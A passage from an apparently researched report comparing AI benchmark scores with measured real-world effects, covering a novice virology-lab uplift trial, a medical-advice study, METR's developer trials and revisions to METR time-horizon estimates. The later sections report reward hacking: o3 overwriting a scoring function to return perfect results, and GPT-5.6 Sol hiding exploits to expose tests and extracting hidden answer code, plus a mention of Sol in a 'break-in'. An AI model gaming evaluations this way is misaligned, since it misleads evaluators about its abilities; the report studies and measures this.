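The researchers had expected far more successes. They chose the size of the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core tasks, an uplift of 21.6 percentage points. Specialists and practised forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12% and 27%, an uplift of 15 points. The measured uplift was −1.4 points, so the researchers' estimate was too high by 23 points and the surveyed group's by about 16.

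Cloning accounts for much of the gap between the expected and actual results. When planning the study, the designers assumed that 85.5% of people with access to models would succeed at cloning, but only about 16% did. Hong and colleagues attribute the error to protocols that were harder for novices than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested.

The trial is strong evidence against gains as large as those predicted. The 95% interval for the difference in core completion runs from 9.9 points in favour of the internet group to 6.9 points in favour of models, which excludes both the 15 points that forecasters expected and the 21.6 points that the designers expected. The ratio of the two groups' completion rates is much less certain, because completion was rare and doubling it would take only a few extra people. Both predictions implied that models would slightly more than double the completion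 rate, which is within the interval for the ratio, since that extends to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues also calculated the trial's chance of detecting a real effect. If models doubled the odds of success, a completion rate of 6.6% would rise to about 12%, and the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting this. If models tripled the odds, the rate would rise to about 17%, and the chance of detecting this was 73%. A null result was therefore the most likely outcome even if models had nearly doubled the completion rate.

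The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that people with AI models would succeed at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as often as the internet group, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the AI models helped at all. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the registered one. It is still the best single estimate of the uplift, and the upper end of the interval suggests that a threefold improvement on a typical task is unlikely.

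Modest gains on each task could still compound. If models multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of three successive steps, the whole sequence would become about 2.7 times as likely to succeed. The trial's estimated multiplier for the core sequence was below 1, so nothing suggests that this happened, but there were too few successes to rule it out.

There was also some evidence of partial progress. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the four tasks after the liquid-handling exercise, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. An attacker would have no reason to stop after eight weeks, and someone who gets further in that time might finish in sixteen.

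### Why the knowledge did not reach the bench

Poor answers were part of the problem. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for cloning they often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People using models submitted their first request for cloning materials sooner than the internet group, but were no quicker to submit a correct one.

Novices also have difficulty noticing such mistakes. Specialists write the questions in tests like the Virology Capabilities Test, using technical terms and including the relevant details. A beginner may not know what to ask, which details matter or whether the reply makes sense. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. Over the eight weeks, people with access to models became less confident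 that models helped, while people without access became more confident that models would have helped them.

The participants may also have used the models poorly. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens in the whole trial, less than the 2.5 million that AISI allowed for a single attempt at a hacking puzzle in its smaller-budget tests. The comparison is rough, because an agent's total includes everything it rereads. Two-fifths of the group never uploaded an image. However, people who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so encouraging more use might not have helped.

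Some evidence suggests that a better setup would have helped with cloning. OpenAI's system card reports that ChatGPT agent, released during the trial, got a perfect score in nearly every run of a related task, writing code to design DNA fragments. Hong and colleagues do not list the agent among the models participants could use. If the chat window was the main limit, the trial underestimated what a beginner could achieve with better software.

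The test scores may have been accurate. Models did answer virology questions better than most virologists. People overestimated the models' effect on novices because they took a knowledge score as a forecast of laboratory success. The trial's designers and the forecasters gave numerical estimates that were too high. Anthropic and OpenAI treated the scores as a reason for caution, and an interval that extends to 2.62 doesn't show that their caution was unnecessary.

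The trial also differs from a real attempt in ways that could raise or lower participants' success. It supplied the laboratory and materials and never required participants to combine the separate tasks into one project, so real beginners would face more obstacles. But it barred participants from studying outside the sessions or asking anyone for help. They were also paid volunteers, while the experts who tested ChatGPT agent were most worried about a resourceful novice who was willing to persist.

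The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members would benefit from a finding of low risk, helped pay for the study. The registered plan and blind judging limit how much this could have affected the results, and Hong and colleagues say funders had no authority over the design.

### Writing a plan and carrying it out

Trials in which people only have to write a plan, like Anthropic's, have found larger effects. In an AISI trial, people without a scientific background wrote instructions for recovering a virus, using either frontier models or only the internet. Those with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions (interval 2.8 to 7.9).

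An odds ratio above 1 is larger than the corresponding ratio of success rates. Suppose 20% of the internet group wrote feasible instructions, which is odds of 0.25 to 1. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.2 to 1, or a success rate of 54%. That would be 2.7 times the internet group's rate, still well above the laboratory estimate of 1.4.

The two findings are compatible because writing is the part of the work that models do best. AISI scores instructions on a ten-point scale and treats anything below five as infeasible because an essential component is missing. It also checked selected AI-written instructions in a laboratory. A beginner can copy a good plan from a model in minutes and then fail for weeks to carry it out. The planning result accurately estimates how much models help with planning, but it would overestimate how much they help someone produce a virus.

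AISI gives a more optimistic account of its own laboratory studies, saying that novices with a model could succeed at hard tasks and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But its public report includes no success rates or comparison with people who lacked a model. The novices who used the model more may also have been more motivated. Until AISI publishes the details, its account adds little to the randomised trial.

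### Why the result does not settle what experts gain

Novices in the trial often failed for reasons that better information could not fix. A trained virologist can already keep cells alive, so the same advice might remove the last obstacle to a difficult experiment. An expert can also reject a wrong sequence and ask more precise questions. But an expert already knows much of what a model could explain, which leaves less room for improvement. The trial included no experts, so it can't show which effect is larger.

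The other evidence about experts is mostly their impressions. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) concludes that Sol gave "meaningful expert uplift" on tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, although people still had to make up for the model's limited judgement. This agrees with what OpenAI's seven experts thought of ChatGPT agent a year earlier. Anthropic's result was less worrying: an expert who spent two days testing whether Opus 4 could help specialists develop new weapons found some uplift in at least one place but considered a seriously concerning amount unlikely.

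Such impressions can be badly wrong. Specialists were among those who wrongly predicted that models would more than double the completion rate in the novice trial, and experienced programmers in a 2025 METR trial misjudged how AI affected their own speed. The size of the uplift for expert biologists is therefore unknown. This doesn't affect thresholds that concern novices, but it matters for judging whether a model could help a state laboratory or a skilled group.

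### No laboratory trial yet with 2026 models

As of early October 2026, no randomised laboratory trial of novices using models released that year appears to have been published. Participants in the 2025 trial began with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks.

Knowledge scores have kept rising. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly ten points above o3, and SecureBio says it beat every human expert on all four of its knowledge tests. The trial gives little reason to expect ten more points to help beginners much, since the models they used already outscored most virologists. Improvements in other abilities could matter more, such as designing DNA correctly without a skilled user's help or interpreting a photograph of a failing experiment. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case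 estimate, and it becomes less informative with each new generation of models.

### Medical advice to the public

Medicine provides a clearer test, because researchers gave the same cases to the models alone and to people using those models. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, a preprint later published in *Nature Medicine*. They gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom short descriptions of everyday medical situations, drawn from a set of ten. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do next, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance.

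The trial randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |
| Control group | About 47% | Not significantly different from people using the models |

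As a forecast of how often the public would identify a condition using the models, the models' own score was at least 60 percentage points too high. A forecast that the models would help people would also have been wrong, because people using them did worse than the control group at naming a condition.

Most of the loss in accuracy happened at two points in the conversation. When Bean and colleagues tested the models alone, they gave them the full description of the case. People typed what they thought was important, and in 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined, the opening message contained only part of the information. The models then named a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, compared with 95% of cases when tested alone. Accuracy fell further after the model replied. Models typically suggested about two possible conditions, only about a third of them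 correct, and users often chose the wrong one or left the right one out of their answer.

Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described similar symptoms of a bleed on the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Better testing of the models alone would probably not have revealed the problem. Bean and colleagues found that neither standard medical exam questions nor conversations with patients simulated by another AI model predicted how real people would do. Simulated patients tend to describe symptoms more completely and follow the answer more closely than real people do.

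The study's participants were imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might describe it more carefully or ask more questions. The models also dated from 2024, and a newer one that asked for missing details could regain some of the lost accuracy. These limits don't affect the comparison between the models' scores and the users' results, because the scores and results come from the same models and the same cases.

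The score of 94.9% fairly measured what the models could do with a complete description. People overestimated the models when they took that score, or a high mark in a medical exam, as a measure of the care a patient would get. The models' advantage over the people who consulted them was also much smaller on the decision that matters most to a patient. Even with the full description, the models chose the right next step only 56.3% of the time, about 12 points more often than those people.

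## Coding benchmarks compared with work in real projects

In programming, as in medicine, a model can do well on a test without helping the person who uses it. Coding agents already had impressive benchmark scores in early 2025, when METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer to do their usual work with AI tools than without them.

### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. The projects also had strict standards for new contributions.

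Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

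Other field studies had counted lines of code or completed changes, which AI can increase without anyone getting more done. METR's developers defined their tasks before the coin flip, so the researchers could compare the time taken:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, each taking about two hours. S was +19%, so a two-hour task took about 23 minutes longer when the developer could use AI. In a February update, METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own predictions, and the 19% figure corrects for this.

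Almost everyone had expected the opposite. The measured saving was −19%, which gives these signed errors:

| Who made the estimate | When | Time they thought AI would save or had saved | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts | Without seeing the results | 39% | +58 points |
| 54 machine-learning experts | Without seeing the results | 38% | +57 points |
| The developers | Before starting the tasks | 24% | +43 points |
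| The developers | After the study | 20% | +39 points |

### What the models scored at the time

SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, consists of 500 past problems from 12 open-source projects. A solution counts as correct if it passes the tests written by the people who originally fixed the problem. The best models of early 2025 solved 40% to 52% of the problems, according to a March 2026 METR study, and these scores partly explain why the slowdown surprised METR. It had also estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% time horizon at about one hour.

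Neither figure is a forecast of time saved, so the benchmark scores can't be called too high or too low here. The error lies in inferring time savings from them. An expert who learned that a model could fix half of a set of real bugs on its own might reasonably have expected it to save a programmer a lot of time.

### METR's explanations

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown, using screen recordings, interviews and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and unclear or mixed evidence for the other ten. The trial was too small to test so many explanations properly, and they call this analysis speculative.

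Some explanations concern how benchmark tasks differ from real ones. A benchmark task is self-contained and a program checks the answer, whereas a ten-year-old project depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. One developer in the trial said the AI behaved like a new contributor and didn't pick the right place to make a change. Another said it couldn't know that a particular line had to stay for compatibility with older versions. By contrast, earlier experiments on small artificial tasks had found large gains, including a 56% speed-up when developers built a very simple web server and could see the tests it had to pass.

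Benchmarks and real projects also differ in the people AI is compared with. Becker (2025) explains in *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality* that METR calculates time horizons from how long tasks take skilled people who are new to them, much like engineers in their first week of a job. A maintainer with five years on the project may need far less time for the same work, so AI has less time to save. The trial gave this idea moderate support, since developers lost more time with AI on the kinds of task they knew best.

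Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and three-quarters said they read every line of AI-generated code. On tasks where they could use AI, they also spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up that code. Becker guesses that a model might have to be right 95% to 99% of the time before developers could safely skip most of the checking. If that's roughly right, a model that solves half of a benchmark is a long way from saving much time.

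The second possibility is that the models could have performed better than they did in the trial. METR spends a lot of effort and tokens getting the best performance from its own agents, whereas Cursor used few tokens at the time. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues list weak elicitation among the possible causes whose role is unclear. Developers who already knew Cursor slowed down about as much as the rest, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours of use. If better prompts or software would have helped, the trial underestimated the best these models could do. It would still be a fair measure of their effect in typical use, because the participants seemed to work much as other Cursor users did.

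The third explanation is that developers misjudge how much AI helps them. They were free to ignore the tools, so access should have slowed them down only if they kept using AI when it took longer. They predicted task times fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times, but they were wrong about the effect of AI even after months of experience. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster. Their mistake is a reason to distrust surveys in which programmers estimate their own time savings.

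### Whether projects would accept the code

The trial measured developers and AI together. To test a model alone on similar work, METR gave 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These tasks had taken the original developers 1.3 hours on average. According to METR's *Research Update* (2025), the model's code passed the human-written tests 38% of the time (±19 points). That is about the rate expected of a model with a one-hour time horizon, so for writing working code, the benchmark result carried over to real projects.

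METR staff then read 15 of the model's submissions and judged that none was ready to merge into the project. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or substandard documentation, and one did not work properly. In this sample, the test results overstated the share of mergeable code by 27 percentage points. With only 15 submissions, though, a true merge rate of up to about 20% would be compatible with seeing none.

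METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one of these submissions mergeable, compared with about 78 minutes to do the task from scratch. So starting from the model's code would save time if writing the instructions, waiting for the result and finding its faults took less than 36 minutes in total. The faults in the code are therefore not enough to explain the slowdown. But the estimates are very rough, and METR's reviewers made them by comparing the code with a finished human version, which a developer doing the task would not have.

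METR's March 2026 study was larger, and its reviewers were maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to 95 problems. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written the code. The solutions came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the oldest, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest.

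The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Some of these rejections were evidently a matter of taste, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a 34% acceptance rate becomes 50%. The adjusted rates were on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Either way, the benchmark greatly overstated how often a model's first attempt would be good enough to merge.

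The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI code about as often as good human code. They may also have recognised some of the old human solutions, which would have raised the 68% and made the adjusted gap look too large. They reviewed the code without the automatic checks that usually run on new code, and some of the problems were years old. However, METR told them to ignore whether the code came with tests, which favoured the models.

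Test scores can also be too low because, as OpenAI points out, tests written for one particular fix may reject other valid ones. This seems to have mattered little here. METR showed the maintainers 31 solutions that had failed the automatic tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had wrongly rejected valid code.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor usually gets a reviewer's comments and tries again. Many rejections were for style or project conventions, which better instructions might fix, but others were for code that broke something else or failed to solve the problem. So the 24 points measure how far the score overstated a model's usefulness without further help, but they are weak evidence of the best a skilled user could have got from it.

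### The follow-up trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code that can work on a task for long periods. Ten of the original developers took part, along with 47 new ones from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. Together they contributed more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
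|---|---|---|
| Original 16 developers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later estimates point to a speed-up, but their intervals include zero. METR also considers the data unreliable, mainly because developers had become less willing to work without AI. More of them declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

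Leaving out tasks of this kind makes the measured speed-up too small. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would cut the time by 5% on seven of them and by 80% on the other three. The true average saving is 27.5%. If the developer submits only the first seven, the measured saving is 5%, even though the coin flips are fair.

Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if the coin flip had ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandoned the hardest of these, the completed ones would make working without AI look faster than it was. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, had trouble saying how long a task had taken, which could have distorted the result in either direction.

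METR believes that AI probably saved developers more time in early 2026 than in early 2025, and that its new estimates are likely a lower bound on the effect for these developers. It describes its data as only very weak evidence for the size of the increase. The argument about missing tasks is convincing, but it relies on developers knowing where AI helps them most, and the first trial showed that they could be badly wrong about that. They may have held back some tasks on which AI only made the work more pleasant.

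### Writing code and releasing software

Studies of large datasets avoid the problem of people refusing to work without AI, but they lack the benefits of randomisation. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main platform for sharing code. They combined public activity records with Microsoft's data on the use of its own AI tools, and matched each developer who adopted a tool with someone who was similarly active exactly one year earlier. They chose the earlier period because many developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

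The figures below show the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, while agents complete a task alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request is a proposal to add changes to a project, and a release is a version of the software packaged for people to use.

| Stage | Output after adopting the tools, relative to before |
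|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Someone who took the 180% rise in commits as a measure of finished software would overestimate the 30% rise in releases by 150 points. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. In their model, if AI multiplies the output of one stage by A while human effort at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage rises by a factor of

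[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is how strongly a stage depends on the previous stage's output, and σ is how easily extra code can replace human effort. They estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, an illustrative value, 2.8 times as much input raises the next stage's output by about 24%. Unlimited input would raise it by only 26%, because reviewers would still have the same amount of time.

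Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, especially on Apple's store, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased on any of the four. The extra apps may have been low quality, or users may not have found them yet.

The study may overstate AI's effect if developers adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, although matching on activity reduces this problem and tests with non-AI tools found only very small effects. The data cover public projects and leave out most software that companies write for their own use. Counting releases could understate the benefit if each release now contains more improvements.

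Data from inside companies show a similar bottleneck. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI-assisted programming, describes records that the vendor Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more with AI, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than their output. These data are observational, so other changes in the companies may account for part of the trend.

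### The direction of the error, and whether it has changed

The benchmark scores of early 2025 overstated how much time AI would save experienced developers on large projects they knew well. The best estimate of that error comes from forecasts of the time saved, which were too high by about 40 to 60 percentage points. The error may well have been smaller or absent for other programmers. Becker and colleagues say their result is consistent with large speed-ups on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and most programmers are not leading contributors to a million-line codebase.

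The shortfall in time saved has probably shrunk since then. The returning developers went from losing time to apparently saving it, and the known biases suggest that the real saving was larger than measured. However, their later interval overlaps with the original one, and the ten who came back may differ from the six who did not. Nobody appears to have collected new expert forecasts for the second trial, so there is no updated signed error to compare with the first trial's +57 and +58 points.

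The gap between passing tests and producing acceptable code shows no clear sign of closing. Benchmark scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance did, which would mean the gap is widening, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The newest model in METR's study dates from September 2025, and Demirer and colleagues' adopters all began using their tools by the end of that year, so neither study can show how the models of late 2026 compare.

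The original trial design may no longer be able to measure how AI affects developers' speed, because the developers who use AI most are the least willing to work without it. Their reluctance suggests that the tools have become more useful but doesn't prove it, since many developers in the first trial kept using Cursor after it had apparently slowed them down. METR is considering shorter trials with better pay, tasks that developers don't choose themselves, and assigning each person to work either always or never with AI. The last option would stop people from withholding particular tasks, but it would probably drive away even more of those who rely on AI.

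## Scores and time horizons revised after publication

METR's trials compared coding scores with a different quantity, the time programmers saved. Testers also sometimes revise a published score because they have added tasks, found a mistake in their calculations or caught a model cheating. The model stays the same, so the change comes from the test or from chance variation between runs.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

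METR uses about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and gives each one a length. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to attempt the work and averages their successful times. For the rest it relies mainly on expert estimates. The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task of length t, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which p is one half. The slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model has a 67% chance on a one-hour task and a 33% chance on a four-hour one. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1 and about a tenth when β is 0.6.

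A time horizon depends on the choice of tasks, the lengths METR assigns to them and how it fits the curve. METR made changes to all three between January and March 2026.

### A larger set of tasks, January 2026

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR revised its test by adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The tasks it removed or changed generally had confusing instructions, scoring errors or an easy way to cheat. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched to Inspect, open-source testing software from AISI.

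For seven models, METR gives both the old and the new 50% horizon, in minutes:

| Model | Old estimate | Old confidence interval | New estimate | Change | Old estimate looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 2.5 to 10.3 | 3.5 | −35% | Too high |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 4.0 to 16.1 | 3.6 | −57% | Too high |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 28 to 94 | 60 | +7% | Too low |
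| o3 | 94 | 48 to 165 | 121 | +29% | Too low |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 44 to 144 | 101 | +18% | Too low |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 68 to 281 | 214 | +55% | Too low |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 110 to 1,268 | 320 | +11% | Too low |

METR originally published horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5. If the new figures are right, the old one for GPT-5 was too low by a factor of about 1.55, and the old one for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 was too high by a factor of about 2.4. The new estimate for that version of GPT-4 is the only one in the table outside its old interval. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o's horizon fell from about nine minutes to about five.

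METR's revision lowered its time horizon estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones, which makes progress look faster. For models released since 2023, its estimate of the horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131.

METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. The new software generally mattered less. When METR ran the old tasks in the new software, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78 and GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. The software therefore can't explain o3's rise to 121 minutes. Both drops were significant, and METR takes them as a sign that its old scaffold got slightly better performance from these two models.

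These changes show only roughly how far the original estimates were too high or too low, because the new tasks probably differ a little in difficulty from the old ones. METR says the update slightly changes the quantity it is estimating. The new figures have narrower intervals but depend more on guesses about the longest tasks. In the new set, people have completed only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more under timed conditions, compared with six of 14 in the old set.

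METR re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and those 14 weren't a random sample. It left out models that were no longer available, would have needed major changes to the scaffold, or had been far from the best of their time.

*How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, helps explain why GPT-5's estimate changed so much. It points out that the leading models' time horizons progressed within the range of one to four hours in 2025, and that METR's original set had only 14 tasks in that range. With so few tasks near the 50% point, adding or removing a handful can change the estimate substantially.

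METR's usual answer is that comparisons between models are more reliable than the figures for single models. A METR researcher, replying to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, conceded that there were too few long tasks but said the differences between models were generally significant, because most of the uncertainty comes from the tasks and all the models attempt the same ones. The January revision only partly supports this. Opus 4.5 stayed ahead of GPT-5, but its horizon fell from 2.1 to 1.5 times GPT-5's.

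### The mistake METR corrected in March 2026

On March 3, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the old calculation did not simply look for the h and β that best matched the results. It maximised

C × (how well the curve fits the results) − β²

with C set to 10. Statisticians call a term like β² a penalty, or regularisation. Here it pulled β towards zero and made every curve flatter than the results justified.

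A curve that is too flat shifts the estimated 50% horizon in opposite directions for strong and weak models. A strong model solves most of the tasks, so its curve falls to 50% only near the longest ones, where there is little data. If the curve is too flat, it reaches 50% at a longer task length, and the horizon comes out too long. A weak model's curve reaches 50% among the shortest tasks, and its horizon comes out too short. The 80% horizon generally came out too short for all models.

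METR fixed this by raising C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible. Recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%, so the earlier figures had been up to 25% too high. This comparison is cleaner than the January one because the attempts and tasks stayed the same and only the calculation changed. A 10% cut would have brought Opus 4.5's January estimate of 320 minutes back to the original 289.

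After finding one mistake, METR looked at how much other reasonable choices would change the results. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time. The figures below are estimates of its 50% horizon from the same set of attempts.

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method after the March fix | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 h |
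| The same slope β for all models | A little over 8 h |
| Adjusting for errors in the estimated task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Using only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, the 50% horizon gets shorter even though the model does better. This happens because the fitted curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks. When a model occasionally fails one, the best fit is a flatter curve with a longer 50% horizon. Without those failures, the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon shrinks while the 80% horizon almost doubles, to more than two hours.

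Using one slope for all models predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than any other method METR tried, including its own. This method would have given Opus 4.6 a time horizon about 30% shorter than the published one.

The adjustment for task lengths matters because those lengths are rough estimates. METR estimates that 80% of the times recorded for individual people fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. METR is likely to have overestimated the lengths of the tasks it recorded as longest, so a model that completes them gets too much credit. The size of the correction is very uncertain, and METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

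The fall on private tasks comes almost entirely from a few of METR's RE-Bench research tasks. On one of them, Opus 4.5 never succeeded and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Solutions to these tasks are public, but Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects Opus 4.6 is just unusually good at this kind of work.

These alternatives mostly shorten the 50% horizons of recent models and often lengthen their 80% horizons. On the calculation alone, the published 50% figures for the strongest models were more likely too high than too low. The choice of tasks creates more uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated, because the best models already complete most of it. METR has warned since May that its measurements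 above 16 hours are unreliable.

### Cheating and faulty tasks in one model's score

A model can also pass a test without doing the work, which testers call reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 replaced the function meant to score its program with one that always returned a perfect result. METR normally counts such an attempt as a failure once a person has confirmed the reward hacking.

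METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, in November 2025. An AI monitor read 385 attempts and flagged 27 as suspicious, and human reviewers confirmed 14 of them, about 4% of the total. Counting those 14 as failures reduced the 50% time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. Without the review, the estimate would have been too high by a factor of about 1.4.

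METR also looked for tasks that the model had failed unfairly and found seven with faults, such as ambiguous instructions or a need for tools the agent didn't have. Dropping them raised the horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, an increase of 28%. The two errors were nearly equal in size and opposite in direction, so correcting both gives an estimate fairly close to the one with neither corrected.

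METR did not adopt the higher figure, because it had searched for faulty tasks only among the failures, and dropping failed tasks can only raise the score. The search would have missed an easy task with an overgenerous scoring rule. Dropping the same seven tasks also raised GPT-5's horizon by about 28%, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: three values for one model

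The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that took part in the Hugging Face break-in, depended almost entirely on how cheating was treated. METR detected a higher rate of cheating by Sol than by any other public model in its standard scaffold. In some attempts, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would score it. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

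| Treatment of the cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | |

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of full-time work. It is so high because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a model this strong. The largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest, while for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the treatment of cheating attempts changed the estimate by a factor of 1.4.

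None of the three ways to score an attempt in which the model cheats is clearly right. Counting it as a failure assumes the model could not have done the task honestly, but a model that takes a shortcut may well have been able to do the task without one. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out is neutral only if the model cheats as often on tasks it could have solved honestly as on tasks it could not.

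If the 11.3 hours is taken as the earlier estimate, it could be too low or too high. It is too low if Sol could have honestly completed some of the tasks it cheated on. It is too high if some cheating escaped detection, or if the flaws in the standard curve lengthen Sol's horizon as they seem to lengthen Opus 4.6's. Settling this would require Sol to attempt the long tasks again without cheating, or METR to build tasks that leave no room for cheating. METR believes its scaffold prompts and task wording also influence how often a model cheats, so part of the 24-fold range may come from the test rather than from Sol.

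METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, and that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based these judgments on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. The threshold verdict may be right, but it has very little support from the time horizon, which METR would normally use to check it.

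### What audits of old test logs found

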